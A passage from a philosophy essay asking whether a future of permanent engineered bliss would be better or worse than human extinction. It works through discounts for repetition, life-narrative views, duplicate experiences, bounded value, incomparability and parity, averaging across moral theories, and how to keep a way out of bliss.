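| Each hour is worth 0.9 of the hour before | 100,000 | 0.2 |

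Even if each hour of the same pleasure is worth less than the last, the total value may have no upper limit. This happens if the *n*th hour is worth 1/*n* of the first, although the total would take more than ten quadrillion years to exceed the value of one ordinary life. How much value more of the same pleasure adds depends almost entirely on how fast the value of each hour declines, and nobody has a principled way of choosing that rate.

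Ordinary lives are repetitive too. If the rule that each hour is worth 0.9 of the last applies to every kind of experience, each kind of ordinary hour can add at most 10 to a life's value, however often it recurs. A life with 1,000 kinds of hour would be worth no more than 10,000, and endless bliss would be worth ten times as much. The ordinary life is worth more only if it contains more than 10,000 kinds of hour, and many people's weeks are much alike.

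If each extra hour of the same pleasure adds less value, a bliss future could be worth little more than extinction, which has zero value, but it can't be worth less. Each hour still adds a positive amount, so the total is at least the value of the first hour.

If the rule applies within each life separately, it also oddly favours short lives, because every new person has a valuable first hour. Engineers who replaced the occupant of one machine every 44 hours would produce a total value of about 20 quadrillion in a billion years, compared with 100,000 if the same person stayed in it. Critical-level views instead favour long lives over short ones. Discounting repetition across people as well would avoid favouring short lives. But then a woman's ecstasy would count for almost nothing if enough strangers had already felt the same, and hardly anyone would say that about her pain.

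### If the person never notices

A hedonist can reply that it is a mistake to discount repeated pleasure. If engineers remove boredom, or erase each hour from memory as it ends, every hour feels as good as the first. Only an onlooker would find such a life dull, as with Yudkowsky's example of an endlessly replayed experience.

A parallel case about pain supports this reply. Suppose a nurse changes a patient's dressing every morning, and the patient forgets the pain by the afternoon. The hundredth change hurts as much as the first, and the nurse has just as much reason to be gentle. If a forgotten pain does not make today's pain matter less, it would be strange for a forgotten pleasure to make today's pleasure worth less. Bramble has to accept that a forgotten experience can reduce the value of a present one, though he can still say that his view depends only on how experiences feel, since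 whether a pleasure is new depends on what the person has felt before.

The reply is weaker against the claim that variety is an extra good. Many people would choose a thousand different days over a thousand copies of one perfect day, even if all the days were equally pleasant and their memory was erased every night. They might think that each copy is worth as much as the first but that variety adds value of its own.

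Removing memory could also undermine the large values that hedonists assign to long-lasting pleasure. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether the value of an experience depends on clock time or felt time. An hour filled with a piece of music can seem like an hour even if the listener later forgets it. Unvarying pleasure might contain nothing that gives a sense of time passing, so a billion years of it might seem no longer than a moment. If value depends on felt time, those billion years might also have no more value than a moment. A hedonist who wanted long felt durations might instead choose digital minds that ran a thousand times faster and experienced a thousand felt hours in one hour of clock time.

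### Lives with a story and lives without one

Another objection to adding up moments is that the order and meaning of events matter. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives with equal amounts of well-being at each level, one that rises from deprivation to success and one that falls from success to misery. Most people think the improving life is better, so he concludes that a life's value is not generally the sum of how well it goes at each moment.

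He thinks a later good can count for more when it makes earlier struggles worthwhile, not simply because it comes later. A politician who wins office after years of failure has earned a reward that makes the struggle worthwhile. If the politician wins the lottery and retires instead, the struggle was unnecessary, even if the money brings just as much well-being. Engineered bliss would be more like the lottery win. It would improve each moment for the woman who was writing a book and raising a daughter, but it would have nothing to do with what she had been trying to achieve. A billion years of it might add little to her life as a whole.

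Velleman thinks a person may reasonably be willing to die with a few good weeks or months still to come, if an earlier death would make a better ending to their life. This view could support a preference for death over permanent bliss. But he also insists that what is good for a person at a given moment is really good for them, whatever it does to their life story, so he can't dismiss the woman's pleasure as worthless.

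Velleman argues that a life's value is not just the sum of the value of its moments, but in a footnote he allows that it would be for someone who spent their whole life semiconscious and inactive. Most people in a long bliss future would likewise have no life story that the pleasure could disrupt, so his argument is weakest against the hedonist in the case where the hedonist most wants to add up moments of pleasure.

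By contrast, he assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about having one good moment after another. He concludes that its good moments don't add up to any total. If the same is true of a brain that feels only undifferentiated pleasure, a billion years of bliss would be no better for it than a minute. But this also implies that an hour of agony is no worse for a cow than a minute of it, which few vets would accept. If longer pain is worse for the cow, it is hard to see why longer pleasure wouldn't be better.

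Kraut rejects much of this. In a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, he argues that goods do not become less valuable over time and that a life's story matters only when it affects the person's experience. He would add up the good in a life and subtract the bad. He ranks human goods above any amount of the oyster's pleasure, and only this ranking lets him avoid the conclusion that the oyster has the better life.

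### Two brains in the same state

Hedonium might consist of countless copies of one blissful mind. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, a galaxy of identical hedonium contains only one small pleasure, and copies after the first add no more.

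Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by considering pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no additional agony, so nobody could object to the copying on that ground. The universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause a new pain or pleasure. Your brain's ability to produce experience would depend on events in galaxies that have no contact with ours.

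His other argument is about evidence. In a universe that large, some observers will measure the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang wrongly. Our measurement of about 2.7 kelvin is good evidence because far more observers get that result if it is true. If identical experiences counted only once, correct and mistaken results could be equally common, and our measurement would be much weaker evidence.

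Bostrom found only one philosopher, Zuboff, who had defended Unification. Zuboff imagined surgeons exchanging two identical brains, at opposite ends of an operating table, piece by piece until all the matter had changed places. You never seem to move from one end to the other, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are still two streams of experience throughout, though the case may be a puzzle about who you are.

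Identical experiences can be hard to count. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on copper wires, then splits every wire and component lengthwise with a thin layer of insulation. He thinks there are now two minds, because each half could respond independently to different inputs, even though both are still doing the same thing. If he is right, a hedonist could double the pleasure in hedonium by adding insulation, and perhaps keep doubling it until the parts were too thin to work. He also argues that unreliable components or partial separation could produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

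Bostrom's arguments for counting two identical experiences as two are strong, but they don't settle how much the second is worth. Someone could accept Duplication and still think that a universe of identical blissful minds is worth less than a varied one. His example of copied pain, though, makes it uncomfortable to say that the second copy adds nothing.

### A limit on total value

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view of value linear if, on a large scale, the most value a civilisation can achieve is proportional to the resources it controls. On such a view, some arrangement of resources produces the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might need a whole planet, or it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Such a future would tend to be very repetitive, unless variety is part of what makes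 the arrangement valuable.

Linear views also imply that extreme gambles are worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people live in our solar system. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of this utopia. Many people think giving up the utopia for such a small chance would be fanatical.

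An upper limit on total value would prevent this. One simple curve with a limit is

V = *x*/(*x* + 1)

where *x* is the amount of good in a future. V rises with *x* but never reaches 1. Suppose a bliss future contains 99 units of good and the best future contains 9,999. On a linear view, bliss is worth about 1 per cent of the best future. On the curve, it scores 0.99 and the best future scores 0.9999, so bliss is worth about 99 per cent as much. People who think bliss is almost worthless should therefore be careful about appealing to a limit on total value. A discount for repetition counts against bliss in particular, but a general limit makes every large, good future look nearly as good as the best.

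Moorhouse and MacAskill raise several objections to such limits. One is that a limit on the value of the whole universe may make hardly any practical difference. The universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so whatever humanity adds would move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and over so short a distance the curve is almost straight. Twice as much bliss would then add almost exactly twice as much value, as on a linear view.

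The limit could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. It then matters whether one puts the good and the bad through the curve separately or subtracts the bad from the good beforehand. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and no bad. If the curve above applies to the good and the bad separately, the scores are

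10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and 5/6 = 0.83

so the smaller, flawless future is better. If one subtracts the bad first, the larger future has 9 units left and scores 0.9, so it wins.

Treating good and bad separately makes a little suffering extremely important. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilisation could fill every star system within reach with good lives and still lose more than half its possible value if the bad in it amounted to one star system's worth. This could favour painless engineered bliss over a much richer future that contains some suffering, but the bliss would have to stay painless almost everywhere and for ever.

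Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit creates a different problem. A future with a million galaxies of good and a million of equally weighty bad is then no better than extinction. If the limit is low enough for the common-sense utopia to count as nearly the best possible future, adding that utopia around a single star would make this whole future nearly the best possible too. It seems absurd that such a small change could matter so much. And if there is a limit on how good a future can be but not on how bad it can be, a very small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. Even a slight risk that engineers would fill the galaxies with agony by mistake could then outweigh all the pleasure they hoped to create. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such views may favour extinction.

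## Whether the outcomes can be ranked at all

Discounts for repetition and limits on total value can change how far a bliss future lies from extinction, but only if the two can be ranked. Someone who has followed all the arguments may still be unable to say which outcome is better. They may not know because they are unsure whether hedonism is true, or whether the electrodes would produce pleasure rather than craving. The word "better" may also be too vague to settle the question, as "bald" is for a man whose hair is thinning. Or the outcomes may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

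If the ranking is unclear because people don't know enough, better neuroscience or a sound argument for hedonism could reveal it. If it is unclear because the terms of the comparison are vague, people could settle it by agreeing on more exact meanings. Neither more knowledge nor more exact terms would help if the outcomes are incomparable.

### A slightly better bliss

Philosophers usually argue for incomparability by imagining a small improvement. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, compare a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul. Many people would find neither holiday better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly nicer meal on the flight to Reykjavik would make Iceland the better choice. Since the meal doesn't make Iceland better, the two holidays are not equal.

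The same argument applies to permanent bliss. Let E be an empty world, B a bliss future, and B⁺ the same future plus an hour of music each year that everyone enjoys.

1. B is not better than E, and E is not better than B.
2. B⁺ is better than B.
3. B⁺ is not better than E.
4. If B and E were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than E.

It follows that B and E are not equally good, so none of the three ordinary relations holds between them.

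A strict hedonist will reject the first premise, and a tranquilist like Gloor will reject the second, because on that view nothing can improve a moment without cravings. The argument is more likely to persuade people who think that intense pleasure is very good and the loss of autonomy very bad, but have no idea how much pleasure would make up for the loss. They can also use it to test whether they think a bliss future is exactly as good as an empty world. If they do, adding an hour of music a year to the bliss future would be enough to make them prefer it.

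People who can't weigh pleasure against lost freedom may still be unable to do so even if engineers double the pleasure. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* defends the possibility of such cases. It argues that an option with one good feature and one bad feature may be neither positive nor negative overall, and not even roughly neutral. A bliss future could be like this. If so, it would be a mistake to place its value near zero just because people can't decide whether it is positive or negative.

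Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl have appealed to the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Extinction is the zero point, so an empty world is not good. If a bliss future is good overall, the principle makes it better than extinction. Someone who accepts the principle can still think the two outcomes are incomparable, but only by denying that the bliss future is good overall. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that start from this principle.

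Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) go further in *The case for comparability*, arguing that no two things are ever incomparable. They think this is part of the logic of words like "better" and "longer", as is the rule that if the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, the soup is better than the dessert. Apparent exceptions may come from changing the meaning of a word halfway through. For example, it is odd to ask whether a seminar is longer than Fifth Avenue, because one is long in time and the other in space. People who can't rank bliss and extinction may similarly be switching from what is better for the individuals to what is better as a continuation of human history. Keeping to one meaning would help some of them, but others are asking which outcome is better all things considered, and they may still be unable to rank the two.

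Some people also refuse on principle to make the comparison. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that refusing to put a price on time with one's spouse is part of being married. Someone could similarly think that respecting human beings includes refusing to ask how much pleasure would make up for losing their freedom. This is a reason not to offer people the trade, but it doesn't show that neither outcome is better. Someone who has to choose between the outcomes still faces the question of which is better.

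### Bliss and extinction on a par

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better, worse or equal to the other, because they can stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". Careers in accounting and skydiving might be on a par, because they are good in very different ways but fall in the same general range of value.

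Part of the case for parity is an argument that works in small steps. Applied to bliss, it starts with a future in which everyone spends fourteen hours a day in bliss and ten in agony. Most people would say this is worse than an empty world, so the two are comparable. Each step then shortens the daily agony by a minute. According to Chang, such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. After 600 steps no agony is left, and the resulting ordinary bliss future must still be comparable with an empty world. If it is not better, worse or equally good, the two must be on a par.

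In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. The puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and Elson thinks "comparable" is vague too. In *Parity and Comparability*, Henrik Andersson raises a different problem. Any large difference consists of many small ones, so anyone who says that no small difference can produce incomparability has already assumed that none exists. Chang replies that the claim about small differences is meant to hold only in certain cases. Someone already inclined to call bliss and extinction incomparable has little reason to grant that this comparison is one of those cases.

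Parity is still an attractive description of some disagreements. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either. If bliss and extinction are on a par in this sense, two people who know all the facts and reason well could prefer different outcomes without either being mistaken.

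Chang also thinks people can resolve such choices by committing to one of the options, which gives them a new reason to choose it. This makes sense for McGinnis's patient, who must choose between an experience machine and death, because the life at stake is her own. It is much less clear how it could work for humanity, because nobody is in a position to make the commitment for eight billion people, let alone for all the generations that engineers might create.

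### Bliss as a borderline case

The argument from small improvements may show only that "better" is vague. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument fails to distinguish strict incomparability from vagueness. Adding an hour of music to a borderline case can leave it borderline, just as adding a few hairs can leave a man neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

John Broome defends this interpretation in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume. He treats a vague word as a collection of exact meanings, which he calls sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Bliss might be better than extinction on a sharpening of "better" that gives autonomy little weight, and worse on one that gives it a lot. Neither outcome would then be definitely better. But B⁺ beats extinction on more sharpenings than B does, so the music brings bliss closer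 to being better than extinction.

Broome thinks his account also explains why some sequences of choices are mistakes. Suppose the last few thousand people on a dying planet can either let humanity end with them or have machines keep them and their descendants in bliss. They turn down B⁺. A year later the best machines have broken, and they accept the lesser bliss, B. If bliss and extinction are incomparable, neither choice seems wrong by itself, yet they end up with B when they could have had B⁺. On Broome's account, every sharpening makes either B⁺ better than extinction or extinction better than B, so one of their choices must have been a mistake, although it may be indefinite which.

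Chang disagrees, in another chapter of the same book, because people need the freedom to change the direction of their lives even when the change leaves them worse off. This argument is persuasive when someone gives up banking for interior design and later goes back to a worse job in banking, but less so when someone's change of mind leaves later generations worse off.

Chang's main objection is that people can settle a vague question by decree, but not a hard choice. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and that settles it. But deciding to call the bliss future better than extinction would leave open whether that future is worth having. This is a good objection to treating the problem as one about words. Broome can reply that some vague words matter much more than "bald" because of what follows from applying them, and that people will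 keep arguing about "better" as long as it guides what they do.

Broome once had a bolder argument that ruled out incomparability. He argued that if it is definitely false that extinction is better than bliss, but not definitely false that bliss is better than extinction, then bliss is definitely better. Elson persuaded him that the general principle behind this argument is false. Elson likes to take holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland, because France is only borderline large. Broome's principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore that France is definitely large. Applied to France and China, the same principle implies that France is definitely not large, which contradicts the first result.

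The principle's failure matters little to someone who thinks bliss might be better than extinction and is definitely not worse. They can't conclude that bliss is definitely better, but they would lose nothing by choosing it.

### Averaging over moral theories

Many people instead think that each moral theory gives a clear ranking, but they don't know which theory is true. A natural solution is to take an average, weighting each theory by their credence in it, which is how confident they are that it is true on a scale from 0 to 1.

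Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Someone has a credence of 0.3 in hedonism, which values the bliss future at 1, as much as the best feasible future. They have a credence of 0.5 in an objective list theory that values it at 0.01, and a credence of 0.2 in a theory on which permanent degradation gives it a value of −2. The average is

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.095

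so extinction comes out slightly better.

But the −2 depends on a choice of scale. On the degradation theory, extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best future and a one-third chance of bliss. That is true if the best future is worth 1 and bliss −2, and equally true if the best future is worth 0.5 and bliss −1. With the smaller numbers, the average becomes

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.105

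and bliss comes out slightly better. Nobody has changed their mind about anything. The calculation is like adding dollars to yen, and its result depends on an exchange rate that none of the theories supplies.

One could avoid exchange rates by counting only which outcome each theory ranks higher. Theories with a total credence of 0.8 rank bliss higher, so bliss would win easily. However, most of that credence belongs to the objective list theory, on which the two outcomes hardly differ in value, and it seems wrong to count a very small difference as much as a large one.

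Averaging is also difficult if a theory implies that the outcomes are incomparable, because it provides no number to include. Leaving the theory out would mean ignoring it, and entering a zero would treat the outcomes as equally good rather than incomparable.

### Looking for an exchange rate

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways of putting moral theories on a common scale. In their example, three utilitarian views each have a credence of one third. All three assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, but they differ on whether there is a limit to how good or how bad a future can be.

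| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of the common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), which collects the series of essays, gives this figure but then says that the utopia is as good as a 54 per cent chance of the best future and a 46 per cent chance of extinction. According to its own table, the first number should be 53 per cent. The error is harmless, since the choice of scale has far larger effects.

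They illustrate those effects with a choice between two policies. A cautious policy gives a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious one gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If all the views are scaled to have the same gap between extinction and the best future, the cautious policy is far better. With eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, I get averages of about 0.53 for the cautious policy and −333 for the ambitious one, almost entirely because of the −10,000 in the table.

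If the scale instead equalises how much value varies across possible outcomes, the cautious policy comes out slightly ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing views in pairs, looking for something each pair has in common. For example, the view with no limits and the view with a limit only on good give the same account of how bad each additional harm is, so one can assume that they measure harms in the same units. The ambitious policy comes out much better on this method.

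They reject any scale that depends on the best or worst feasible future, because the size of the universe would then affect how much weight each theory gets. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On such a scale, this discovery would have cut the weight of the view with no limits to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. They find equalising variation more plausible and take the pairwise method seriously, but the two methods give different answers about which policy is better. They therefore draw no strong conclusion, but suggest that views without limits should probably carry more weight when all the options are better than extinction.

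The same methods can reverse the ranking of bliss and extinction. In the example, suppose the worst feasible future is worth −1 according to hedonism and the objective list theory, and −3 according to the degradation theory.

| What all the theories agree on | Bliss on the degradation theory | Average value of bliss |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | −2 | −0.095 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | −1 | 0.105 |
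| The gap between the worst future and extinction | −0.67 | 0.172 |

A pairwise comparison could favor the bliss future even more. Hedonists and objective list theorists both value pleasure, so one might assume that they value each hour of pleasure equally and that objective list theorists also value other things. The bliss future would then be worth 1 on both theories, and the best future on the objective list theory would be worth 100. With the degradation theory still at −2, the average is 0.4. But one could just as well assume that the two theories agree about the value of an ordinary good life, which would give a different answer.

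*Beyond Existential Risk* finds no consensus on how to compare value across moral theories, or on whether such comparisons mean anything. It also warns that some methods let extreme theories dominate the result. Suppose that each theory in an endless series makes hedonium 100 times as valuable as the one before, and is a tenth as likely to be true. Each theory then adds ten times as much to the probability-weighted average as the last, so the total grows without limit. Someone using such a method would be guided by the theories that value hedonium most, however unlikely they thought those theories were.

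### What a ranking would change

Whether bliss scores slightly above or slightly below zero often matters less than one might expect. Let *g* be the value of the future that people would otherwise have, and *v* the value of permanent bliss. Removing one percentage point of the risk of bliss gains *g* − *v*, and adding one point of extinction risk loses *g*. To avoid one point of the risk of bliss, it is therefore worth accepting up to

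(*g* − *v*)/*g*

points of extinction risk.

| Value of bliss | Acceptable extinction risk if *g* is 1 | Acceptable extinction risk if *g* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None, since bliss is better than the alternative |
| 0.105 | 0.895 | None, since bliss is better than the alternative |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| −0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| −0.095 | 1.095 | 1.95 |
| −2 | 3 | 21 |

If the alternative is the best feasible future, someone who thinks engineered bliss is almost worthless and someone who thinks it is slightly worse than extinction should support nearly the same policies, because both should treat a percentage point of bliss risk as about as bad as a percentage point of extinction risk. A hedonist would disagree, since a hedonist has no reason to accept any extinction risk to avoid bliss.

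Whether bliss has positive or negative value matters more if the alternative is mediocre. MacAskill expects that a future in which humanity survives would be worth less than 10 per cent of the best feasible one. With *g* at 0.1, the two averages from the illustrative example lead to opposite policies. If bliss averages 0.105, it is slightly better than what people could otherwise expect, so they should not try to avoid it. If it averages −0.095, they should accept almost two percentage points of extinction risk to avoid one percentage point of the risk of bliss.

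Reducing the risk of extinction can also make the future less valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists with biological weapons from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value is 99 per cent of what it could be without the government and 95 per cent with it, so the government would do more harm than good. Suppose a different government would remove the same 1 per cent risk but had a 2 per cent chance of wiring everyone for permanent bliss, and would otherwise do no harm. If *g* is 1, this government would raise the expected value only if bliss is worth more than 0.5.

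Someone who can't rank engineered bliss against extinction, but thinks an ordinary future would be better than both, can still support anything that makes both less likely. They need a ranking only when a policy reduces one risk but increases the other, or when an ordinary future is no longer possible.

### Futures that are partly bliss

Bostrom has proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole should follow a simple rule and maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule works well if nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, because preventing catastrophe is then the only thing that makes much difference. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that futures probably don't divide so neatly, and engineered bliss is a good example.

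Different groups might control different parts of space. Suppose wireheads occupy 90 per cent of it and flourishing societies the rest, and that value is proportional to resources. If bliss is worth 0.01 and flourishing is worth 1, this future scores 0.109. If the wireheads' share falls to 80 per cent, it scores 0.208, nearly twice as much, although no catastrophe has been prevented. The outcome might depend on an early agreement about who may settle where.

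Another reason is uncertainty. Someone who is unsure whether bliss is worth 1 or 0.01 can't confidently put it in either category, and its expected value is between the two.

Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all improve over time until they were close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to have a change of heart. A civilisation in permanent bliss would be an even clearer exception, because it could be peaceful, safe and happy for billions of years without anyone wondering whether life could be better.

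### Keeping a way out

When people don't know which of two outcomes is better, they have a reason to prefer the one they can undo. Extinction is final for humanity. If people are alive in bliss, someone might one day switch off the electrodes. Let *r* be the chance that this happens early enough for people to go on to a future worth *g*. The bliss future is then worth

(1 − *r*)*v* + *rg*

With *v* at −0.095 and *g* at 1, bliss is better than extinction if *r* is above about 9 per cent. With *v* at −2, *r* has to be above 67 per cent. A modest chance of escape is therefore enough to make bliss better than extinction when *v* is mildly negative, but not when it is strongly negative.

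But *r* could be close to zero. Unlike a prisoner, someone in perfect bliss would not want to leave, and engineers might have removed the capacity to want anything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly, storing backups in many places and checking its goals against the originals. If the constitution required permanent bliss, people would have no real chance of escape, even though they were alive.

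The same machines could preserve a way out if people planned for one beforehand. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends temporary bans on settling space and clauses that make major international laws lapse unless people renew them. A similar rule for bliss could require the machines to bring everyone back to an ordinary state of mind every ten years and ask whether they wanted to return to bliss. Some people could stay out of bliss to check that the machines were following the rule.

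Such a rule would not settle whose judgement to trust. People who had just left the bliss might ask to return because it was wonderful, or because they craved it, as Portenoy's patient craved her stimulator. People who had never tried it might vote to end it because they did not know what they were taking away. The rule also does not help with beings who never had an ordinary state of mind, such as hedonium or people engineered for bliss from the start.

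It would be safer to put off the decision. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society well placed to reach a very good future without having chosen one in advance. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions after careful thought. Such a society could allow research on gradients of bliss, or let individuals try stronger forms for a while, without committing everyone forever.

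Waiting is also risky. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, a century of delay would carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent, so it would be worthwhile only if it made the future at least 10.5 per cent more valuable, given that humanity survived. A society that had already made itself safe could reasonably wait much longer.
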